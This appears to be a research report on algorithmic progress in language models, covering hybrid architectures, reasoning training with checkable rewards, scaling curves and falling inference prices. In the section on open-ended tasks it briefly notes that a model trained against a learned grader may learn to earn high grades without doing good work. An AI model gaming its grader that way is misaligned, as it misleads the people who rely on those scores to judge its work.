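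Merrill and colleagues ran the most informative comparison at a realistic scale. They trained Olmo Hybrid, a model with 7 billion parameters, on up to 6 trillion tokens and kept it as close as possible to the earlier Olmo 3. Olmo 3 already used sliding-window attention in three quarters of its layers, and they replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer, which correspond to compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5 and 2.

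They also fitted scaling laws to models of about 60 million to 1 billion parameters trained on identical data, and found no detectable difference between the exponents for the hybrid and the transformer. With the exponents fixed at 0.22, the constant in the data term was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. This 13% difference means that the transformer needs about 1.8 times as much data to bring the data term down to the same value, since (94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8. Their more flexible fit projects a data saving that rises from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion. That projection is uncertain, because the predicted advantage in loss at 10²² FLOP is 0.042, with an interval that includes zero.

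The hybrid also did better on long texts. On RULER, which tests finding and combining information in long inputs, it scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3 when both used the same method for extending their context. At 4,000 tokens the hybrid scored 3 points lower. Moonshot AI's researchers report in *Kimi Linear* that a hybrid with 48 billion parameters beat full attention on both short and long texts after equal training on 1.4 trillion tokens. At a million tokens, that model produced one token every 1.84 milliseconds, compared with 11.48 for latent attention, according to *Exact Linear Attention* (2026). K3 is essentially an enlarged version of the same model.

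*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) finds that, in hybrids below 1 billion parameters, the few remaining full-attention layers mainly determine how well the model handles long texts, while the other layers affect how quickly it learns to do so. This reliance on full attention is also a weakness. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) shows that training a hybrid on written-out reasoning can disrupt its full-attention layers and damage its recall of distant text.

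In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI attributes a 2.5-fold improvement in scaling efficiency over K2, released a year earlier, to the new architecture together with better data and training recipes. This is close to the threefold annual progress that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 and far below Ho's later best guess of tenfold. The company doesn't define scaling efficiency, though, and the figure may leave out progress in post-training.

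### Looped models and text diffusion

A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times before predicting the next one, which gives it the depth of a larger network without more parameters. The repeated passes also let it do some of its reasoning in its internal activations, or latent space, instead of in written steps. Compared with an ordinary model of the same effective depth, a looped model needs less memory for parameters but about as many FLOP. For example, a model with 1.4 billion parameters that loops four times does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary one with 5.6 billion.

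*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) reports on a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, trained on 800 billion tokens. Its scores on reasoning benchmarks rose as it looped more times, up to the compute load of a model with about 50 billion parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) reports on looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, that matched some ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters. In controlled experiments, looping helped these models combine the facts they had but not store more of them. The models in both papers are hundreds of times smaller than K3.

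Text diffusion changes the order in which a model generates text. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them at once, keeps the predictions to which it assigns the highest probability, and repeats until no blanks remain. If it fills 200 blanks in 20 rounds, it makes 20 passes through the network, compared with 200 for a model that generates one token at a time. This can be much faster on a chip that spends most of its time reading parameters from memory. But each pass covers all 200 positions, so in the simplest version the diffusion model performs 20 times as many FLOP.

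Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens and found it competitive with Meta's Llama 3 of the same size. When they trained diffusion and ordinary models on the same data, at up to 10²³ FLOP, the results were similar overall, so diffusion has no clear advantage in training compute when fresh text is plentiful. It does better when text is scarce. Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, found that diffusion models kept learning from the same text for up to about 100 repetitions, compared with about 4 for ordinary models, probably because each repetition hides different words. This benefit requires much more compute, so diffusion would become more attractive if developers had spare compute but too little new text. The experiments used small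 models, however.

### Whether general intelligence needs a new architecture

All these designs make a model more efficient or somewhat better at what transformers already do. Some researchers argue that AGI requires abilities that no amount of such improvement will produce.

One such ability is continual learning. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so whatever it learns during a task is lost once the text leaves its context. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that "LLMs don't get better over time the way a human would". He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then writing down what went wrong for the next student to read. David Silver and Richard Sutton, pioneers of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that future agents will "inhabit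 streams of experience, rather than short snippets of interaction" and learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, puts more weight on world models, which predict how a situation will change in response to an action. He thinks that text contains too little information about the physical world and that a system should learn from video and other sensory data, then plan by comparing the outcomes it predicts. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, stresses sample efficiency, which is how much a learner learns from each example. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he said that current models generalise far worse than people and that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours.

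The usual reply is that developers can keep closing these gaps by scaling what they have. A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, or more than 80 hours of speech, and a model can save notes for later sessions. *DeepSeek-V4* presents such contexts as a way to support longer tasks and a foundation for learning after release. Moonshot AI reports that K3 reproduced a set of astrophysics results in about two hours, a job that would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. Examples like this show that a model can do long and difficult work without changing its parameters, but not that doing the work would make it better at the next such job.

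Updating a model's parameters after release tends to overwrite older knowledge. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin et al., 2025) taught new facts to a small model and then tested it on questions it could answer before. Updating all the parameters lowered its score by 89%. The score fell by only 11% when the updates were limited to a few entries in a memory layer, and the model learned the new facts just as well. The memory layer is an addition to a transformer, so fixing forgetting may not require a wholly new architecture, although learning isolated facts is much easier than learning a job.

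Merrill and colleagues tested whether small models could keep track of a changing state, which a world model needs to do. The models read short programs that updated a set of variables, then predicted a final value. The transformer's accuracy dropped rapidly as the number of updates grew, while the hybrid stayed almost perfect up to 128 updates. The hybrid's result depended on letting β exceed one half in the Gated DeltaNet equation. Above that value, an update reverses the sign of a stored value, which lets the state work like a switch. Without that option, the hybrid's accuracy at 128 updates fell to 36%. Changing some of the transformer's layers was enough to remove its weakness in this test. In principle, a transformer can also work around the weakness by writing down the intermediate states.

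LeCun's alternative has experimental support in robotics. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from more than a million hours of internet video to predict abstract representations of missing parts of a scene rather than every pixel. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers. It differs from a language model in its data and in what it learns to predict, so its success supports LeCun's view of training more than any case for a new architecture.

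The gap in sample efficiency between children and language models is much larger than any saving from these architectures. By a common estimate, children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Olmo Hybrid's 6 trillion tokens contain about 45,000 times as many words, and the projected 1.9-fold saving would still leave a factor of more than 20,000. The comparison is unfair to the model in some ways, since children also learn by seeing and acting, and a language model acquires far more factual knowledge than any child. Developers can compensate with compute on tasks that have abundant data or that a model can practise at scale, so Sutskever's objection matters most for work that offers only a few examples to learn from.

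## Experiments on reasoning training and longer thinking

Reasoning models learn largely by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI released the first of them, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1 and published its method. Both models did much better at mathematics and science than ordinary models with similar training compute, but they wrote far more text for each answer. Researchers have since tried to separate the effect of the training from that of the extra text, and to find out how much further developers can scale each one.

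### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

Developers start with a pre-trained model, usually one that has also learned to imitate some worked solutions, and then repeat a short training loop. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical version. The model receives 48 mathematics problems and writes 16 solutions to each, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per solution. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and assigns a reward, such as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For coding problems, the program can run the model's code against tests. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the 16 solutions to the same problem. The optimiser makes the tokens of solutions with positive advantages more probable and those of solutions with negative advantages less probable.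 The updated model then writes the next batch of solutions.

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so a correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one has −0.25. A common method, GRPO, divides these by the standard deviation of the 16 rewards, 0.43, which gives 1.73 and −0.58. If all 16 solutions are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Khatri and colleagues therefore permanently removed any problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time.

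Every token in a solution receives the same reward, so training also reinforces any useless steps in a correct solution. But useful steps appear more often in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, so over many attempts training reinforces them the most.

At first, this training used little compute compared with pre-training. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early version of R1, which Khatri and colleagues estimate was 3.75% of the compute for pre-training. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

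Writing out steps also lets a network carry out a longer calculation. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. Kimi K3 can therefore run at most 93 layers in sequence before it has to produce a token. Wider layers do more work in parallel, but they don't help when each step depends on the last. If the model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can read it at the first layer and continue from there, so a thousand tokens of reasoning allow up to 93,000 consecutive layers of computation. A model that can't do twenty successive multiplications in one pass may manage them by writing down each product.

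### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and teams of agents

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model reason for longer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates from OpenAI's launch chart for o1 that a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's score on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, from about 20% to about 80%. Ord found similar gains in several other models, though some level off below 80%.

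Several copies of a model can also divide a task. Typically, one copy plans the work, others do parts of it in parallel in separate contexts, and the first combines the results. Together, the copies can handle more material than fits in one context, but they still have to do steps that depend on each other in order. Epoch AI wrote in August 2025 that many such systems relied on elaborate prompts, and it expected developers to start training agents to work together.

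A third option is to sample many solutions and use a checker to pick one that works. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

Pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

At p = 10%, the probability that at least one of 22 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9²², or just over 90%. This applies to one problem. A model that scores 10% on a whole benchmark may solve half the problems on 20% of tries and never solve the rest, in which case 22 tries would raise its score to only about 50%.

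The calculation also assumes a perfect checker. Without a checker, a random choice among the 22 solutions is right 10% of the time, the same as a single try. Taking the most common answer works if mistakes are scattered over many answers. But if the correct answer appears in 10% of solutions and one mistake appears in 30%, this method usually chooses the mistake, and with more samples it almost always does.

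An imperfect checker also limits the gain, especially on hard problems. The table shows the chance that an accepted solution is correct if the checker accepts every correct solution and a small share of wrong ones.

| Success rate per try | Checker accepts 1% of wrong solutions | Checker accepts 5% of wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 69% |
| 1% | 50% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 2% |

More tries don't improve these figures, because accepted mistakes increase in proportion to accepted correct answers. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, since it reinforces any answer that passes the check, including wrong ones. This is why developers began with mathematics and programming, where answers are easier to check.

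### The gain from early reasoning models

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg expressed the improvement from reasoning as a compute-equivalent gain. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models. They used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute an ordinary GPT model would need to match o1's score, then divided this by the compute of GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably used to develop o1. On GPQA Diamond, which contains PhD-level science questions, the gain was a factor of about 9. Other pairs of models and two mathematics benchmarks gave factors between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

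Users could turn extended reasoning on or off in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which made it possible to roughly divide the gain between reasoning training and longer thinking. Ho and Berg assumed that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. With extended reasoning off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed about half the gain on a logarithmic scale, and turning extended reasoning on added the other half. If the whole gain is tenfold, each half is about threefold. But even with extended reasoning off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of the first half came from inference. Extended reasoning multiplied the output by another 10 to 20. The tenfold saving in training compute thus came with 20 to 60 times as many output tokens per question.

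Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain because they had few models, test questions may have leaked into training data, and they had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. They also thought reasoning was plausibly a bigger improvement than the transformer, at least on these benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues later estimated the transformer's improvement at a few hundredfold at 2023 scale, which makes that doubtful, although their estimate concerns loss on ordinary text rather than benchmark scores.

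### How performance grows with reinforcement learning

A tenfold gain from the first reasoning models doesn't show what the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning will bring. Khatri and colleagues studied this in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They found that the share of problems a model solves, R, follows an S-shaped curve in training compute C:

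R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose the score starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60% and B is 2. The model scores 40% at C_mid, 52% at twice that compute and about 58% at four times. At ten times it scores just under 60%, so more of the same training can add almost nothing.

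The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half, with a ceiling of about 61% on problems held back from the training set. Khatri and colleagues found that many popular refinements mainly change how fast a model approaches its ceiling, but a few choices raised the ceiling. In their basic recipe, calculating the network's final layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The chips that generated solutions had computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens than the chips that updated the parameters, and the higher precision reduced these differences. The change mattered much less once they combined it with their other improvements.

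Allowing longer solutions and using larger models also raised the performance ceiling. Increasing the length limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a better final score. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the smaller model with one-sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. The ceiling therefore depends on the model and training recipe, and a developer who reaches it may be able to raise it by changing either.

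In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such curves also predict scores outside the training subject. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Both the S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis fitted the early data almost perfectly. The straight line then predicted the mathematics-only run better, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-shaped curve had predicted. Predictions were reliable for mathematics benchmarks but not for coding and planning.

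In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) extrapolated much further by training small networks on two video games. Raw game scores rose too unevenly to predict, so they compared every pair of trained agents on the same game levels and calculated Elo ratings, as in chess. The ratings rose by about 240 points in one game and 224 in the other for each tenfold increase in compute. In one game, however, the best model size fell over part of the range before rising again. Because of this, Zheng and colleagues argue that scaling laws need not exist for every task.

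| Study | Models | Increase in compute beyond the fitted data | Accuracy of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | 8-billion-parameter language model | 2-fold | Close |
| Cheng and colleagues | 14-billion-parameter language model | nearly 2-fold | Close in mathematics, unreliable in coding and planning |
| Zheng and colleagues | Small game-playing networks | up to 100-fold | Close when measured in Elo |

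The returns also depend on pre-training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess because they could control all of the models' training data. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, trained them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, a lower pre-training loss reliably predicted a higher final score. Models pre-trained on more games also improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

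Reinforcement learning is therefore more productive when a model has had more pre-training. With little total compute, Shen and colleagues got the best results by spending almost all of it on pre-training. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning in their smallest model rose from 5% to 32%. They found the same link between pre-training and later gains in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, though they didn't work out the best division of compute for it.

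### Whether the training adds new abilities

Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. According to Shen and colleagues, Yue's group compared reasoning models with the base models they were trained from. The reasoning models solved more problems when each model had only a few tries per problem, but with many tries the base models solved as many or more.

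A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 10% of tries and another on 1%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single try rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 1,024 tries, though, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model could solve only the first.

One reply is that, with enough tries, a model can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning. Wen and colleagues showed that scoring the reasoning as well as the answer can change how trained models compare with their base models. Another reply is that short training runs on familiar problems leave little to discover. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of tasks and reported that it found solutions the base model could not reach.

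Cheng and colleagues obtained both results in one set of experiments. After training on 48,000 mathematics problems, their models usually did better with one try and worse with 1,024 tries, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, training raised its score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one try and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark. So the effect of reinforcement learning on the range of solvable problems depends on the base model, the training data and the test.

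They also compared the strategies in the two models' solutions to 240 questions. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions followed a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 solutions to the same question. These strategies weren't necessarily new, since a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time is missing from 16 samples 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues prove that a model can solve more problems within a fixed number of tries just by using its rare existing strategies more often.

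The chess experiments show the same mixture in single moves. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. For all but the smallest model, the share of puzzles solved within 16 tries hardly improved.

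The evidence supports Yue's account of how the training works, at least for runs of this size, but the practical effect could still be large. If training raises the chance of finding a solution from one in a million to 10%, most users can get a solution that they couldn't realistically get before. Reliability also matters more on longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has a less than 1% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has about a 90% chance.

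### Ord's case that the cheap gains are running out

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning extracts very little information from each hour of computing. In pre-training, the model learns from every token. Each token is one of 50,000 to 100,000 possibilities, so it carries at most about 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits once the model can predict most of the text.

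A task with a pass-or-fail result gives at most 1 bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is. The model gets the full bit only if it succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10% it gets 0.47 bits, and at 99% only 0.08. Early reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, so they received less than 0.0001 bits per token. For a task that takes a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses that a model writes about a million tokens, so it gets less than a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that pre-training provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much information per unit of compute as training on pass-or-fail results.

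Ord admits that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some information is far more useful than other information. For example, learning whether a method solved a problem matters much more than learning the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. Developers can also give partial credit. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes rules that reward progress during an attempt and learned verifiers that score intermediate reasoning, though running the verifiers also takes compute.

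Ord's second argument uses OpenAI's results. In the o1 chart, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the effect of a hundredfold increase in inference compute. Ord concludes that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The o1 chart implies about 4,000 times, but a later chart for o3 fits his rule of thumb. He combines this rule with estimates that 100 times more pre-training is worth about 1,000 times more inference, and calculates that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

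The first increases in reasoning training added little to total training compute because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning grows from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, the total rises by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought in October 2025 that leading developers were close to this point. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* projected that reasoning training would then grow only as fast as training compute overall, about fourfold a year. The phase in which reasoning training could grow tenfold with little added compute is probably over, since Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training have started to overtake pre-training in compute.

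Ord's figure of 10,000 is much less certain. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axis and that the slopes are estimated from only a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, though the experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the cost.

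There is also a gap between Ord's two arguments. A commenter on *How well does RL scale*, the forum version of his essay, pointed out that a constant 10,000-fold loss of efficiency would shift reinforcement learning's curve sideways on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Ord partly agreed and suggested that attempts growing longer during training could explain the difference in slope. In DeepSeek's training, the average attempt grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps, which would halve the slope. The commenter guessed that matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, rather than a million times more.

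Ord worries that models will need ever longer reasoning for harder tasks, and that users must pay for it every time. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, responds that even a high initial price should be compared with what a person would charge for the same task, according to Epoch AI. A Redwood Research article that credits Greenblatt's ideas argues that Ord's method greatly overestimates what models cost per hour of human work, and that any extra spending on inference would let models complete longer tasks than the current trend predicts. Epoch AI also reports that the amount of inference needed to reach a given score falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's models needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025 and about 5 million in December.

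Epoch AI accepts Ord's central observation that reinforcement learning helps largely by making long reasoning useful, and that it doesn't seem to fit more steps into each pass through the network. But the same training can also raise the score at which longer reasoning stops helping. In that case, an older model given 100 times more inference compute would still not match a newer one. Ord's arithmetic is a reason to expect slower growth in reinforcement learning compute, but it doesn't show how much capability the next tenfold increase will add.

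### Transfer to open-ended tasks

The value of this training for general AI depends on how far skills learned on checkable problems carry over to other work. Ord predicts they will carry over less than skills from pre-training did. A model that learns from internet text picks up thousands of subjects its developers never planned for, while reinforcement learning covers only the tasks developers choose. He points to DeepMind's earlier game-playing agents, which became superhuman at one game but usually got worse at learning a second.

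Reasoning models have done better than that comparison suggests. Ho and Berg compared pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models on Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, but they gained more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. The gains were small on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photo was taken, and on a test of creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview was little better at personal writing and editing. But on AidanBench, which asks for many original answers to open-ended questions, o1 and several other reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, a larger model known for its writing. Most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, so the 10% probably understates how often reasoning fails to help in ordinary work.

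Results from controlled training are less consistent. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one got better and the other got worse. They attribute this to the strategies that the training favours. A model tends to reuse these strategies on tasks that resemble the training problems, which helps if they suit the task and hurts if it needs a different approach. Models trained to imitate written solutions forgot more than models trained by reinforcement learning, although the Qwen model trained by imitation did better on GPQA Diamond.

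Even tasks with checkable answers don't all benefit equally. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures concentrated in mathematics and programming, but not on WeirdML V2, an unusual programming test that allows only five submissions and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. However, WeirdML V2 had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a speedup.

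Developers are trying to extend reasoning training to tasks that a simple program can't grade. OpenAI's work on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems require written proofs, included general techniques for tasks that are hard to verify. For essays, business plans or research proposals, a learned grader has to replace the exact check, and a model in training may learn to write text that earns a high grade without being good.

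## Price records: what it costs to reach a given score

Estimates based on training compute leave out the cost of running a model. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B was cheaper to train than an older Qwen model but cost more to run. Developers can also do the reverse by training a small model on far more text than Hoffmann's rule recommends, which wastes training compute but makes every later answer cheaper. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score reflects the cost of running the model. Companies also publish their prices, while few disclose how much compute they use. But a price includes the seller's profit margin, so it can fall without any technical change.

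### Price per token and price per task

Companies charge software developers for each token, so the cost of a task is

price per task = tokens used × price per token

A real bill adds up several such products, because input tokens cost less than output tokens, and recently processed input costs even less.

Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and writes 500 tokens to answer a question. The answer costs half a cent. A year later, a reasoning model costs $2 per million tokens but writes 10,000 tokens to answer the same question, so its answer costs two cents. The price per task has quadrupled even though the price per token has fallen by 80%.

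The cost of a task can also fall faster than the price of a token. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Its tokens were only 20% cheaper, or 60% for cached input, so it must also have used fewer of them. A single model's cost per task also depends on how long the user lets it reason. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, lists GPT-6 Astra at $1.42 per task on the lowest effort setting and about 4.4 times as much on the most expensive one.

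### Price falls from 2024 to 2025

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines token prices from archived web pages with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025 and come from each model's cheapest provider. The largest sample, for the science test GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. The smallest has 21 prices for 19 models and covers SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from public code repositories.

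They fitted the formula

ln(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × t

Here t is time in years, and the logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores change little. The constant c gives the price trend at a fixed score, so if c is −1.53, the price of reaching that score falls by a factor of e^1.53, or about 4.6, each year.

The main analysis excludes any model that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The last column shows the fall in price divided by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware.

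| Benchmark | Models | Price fall per year | 90% interval | Without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | all | ×5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | ×3.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | open-weight | ×4.6 | 2.2 to 9.6 | ×3.2 |
| AIME (practice version) | all | ×11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | ×8.2 |
| AIME (practice version) | open-weight | ×4.7 | 1.9 to 11.3 | ×3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | all | ×4.7 | 0.7 to 32 | ×3.3 |

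Open-weight models help to separate technical progress from changes in profit margins. Any cloud company can run them, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the chips. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the fall in open-weight prices, about 3-fold a year after removing hardware gains, as algorithmic progress in inference. They attribute the faster fall in prices across all models to shrinking margins. The difference is a factor of only 1.15 a year on GPQA Diamond (5.3 / 4.6), but 2.5 on AIME.

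The hardware correction is slightly too large. The researchers assume that the cost of a given amount of computation falls by 30% a year, but the Epoch AI estimate they cite is that performance per dollar rises by 30%. Dividing by 1.3 instead of 1.43 raises the GPQA result from 3.2 to 3.5, a small change compared with the interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

The choice of models matters far more. When the researchers included every open-weight model, the price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improvements alone would explain. They point out that developers also optimise for speed and for abilities GPQA doesn't test. The 3-fold figure therefore describes the cheapest models at a given score, not typical ones. An energy study they cite in support found a 3.1-fold gain with hardware held fixed, but over two years, or about 1.8-fold a year.

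### Epoch AI's estimate of thirteenfold a year

Epoch AI's newer estimate is higher. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest price of reaching a given score has fallen 47% each quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The estimate draws on about three years of data from five benchmarks, which the Portuguese technology site Pplware lists in *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* as GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath, a practice version of AIME and two sets of game puzzles. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in the games.

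In Roodman and Bye's featured example, a model from OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 at about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop in price. That rate of decline, more than 80-fold a year, is far from typical.

Prices fall fastest when a capability is new. The price of reaching a given score drops by an average of 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) just after a model first reaches it, and by 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern, with prices falling 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. Epoch AI hasn't tested this explanation. If it is right, the fastest price declines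 are the least reliable measure of technical progress.

Nils Lehr, commenting on the article, objected that investors let AI companies sell at a loss. A constant subsidy would lower all prices by the same proportion and leave the trend unchanged, so subsidies would have to grow every year to explain the fall. Growing subsidies could explain some of the fall, but they are unlikely to explain a factor of 13 every year.

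The estimate also assumes a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead tracked the wider market, using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year over 2025 and 2026. Prices for the same model fell by only about 10% a year, because companies seldom reprice old models and instead release better or cheaper ones. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices dropped.

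Benchmark contamination, where test questions leak into training data, also adds uncertainty. When Zhu excluded benchmarks suspected of contamination, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated yearly price change shifted by a factor of 1.6. A benchmark can therefore rank models correctly but give the wrong rate of progress, because the rate depends on how far apart the models are.

Dividing Epoch AI's 13-fold fall by the same 1.43 for hardware leaves a 9-fold fall, which still includes the effects of lower margins and tuning to benchmarks. The 3-fold figure from open-weight models is a better guide to technical progress in serving, though it comes from two benchmarks and less than two years of prices. Multiplying either figure by Ho's tenfold estimate for training would count some improvements twice, because a better training method that lets a small model match a large one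 reduces both training compute and price.

### GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

In November 2026, OpenAI's smaller model GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, matching GPT-6 Astra, the flagship OpenAI had released about ten weeks earlier. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Sol's cost per task at about 15% of Astra's. Sol's price is $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Astra. The lower prices alone would reduce the cost per task to 20% of Astra's, so Sol must also have used roughly a quarter fewer tokens, if the mix of input and output was similar.

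OpenAI hasn't published either model's size or serving cost, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the fivefold difference in token price is profit. The models also aren't interchangeable. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, mainly because it more often left out key facts when answering questions about code.

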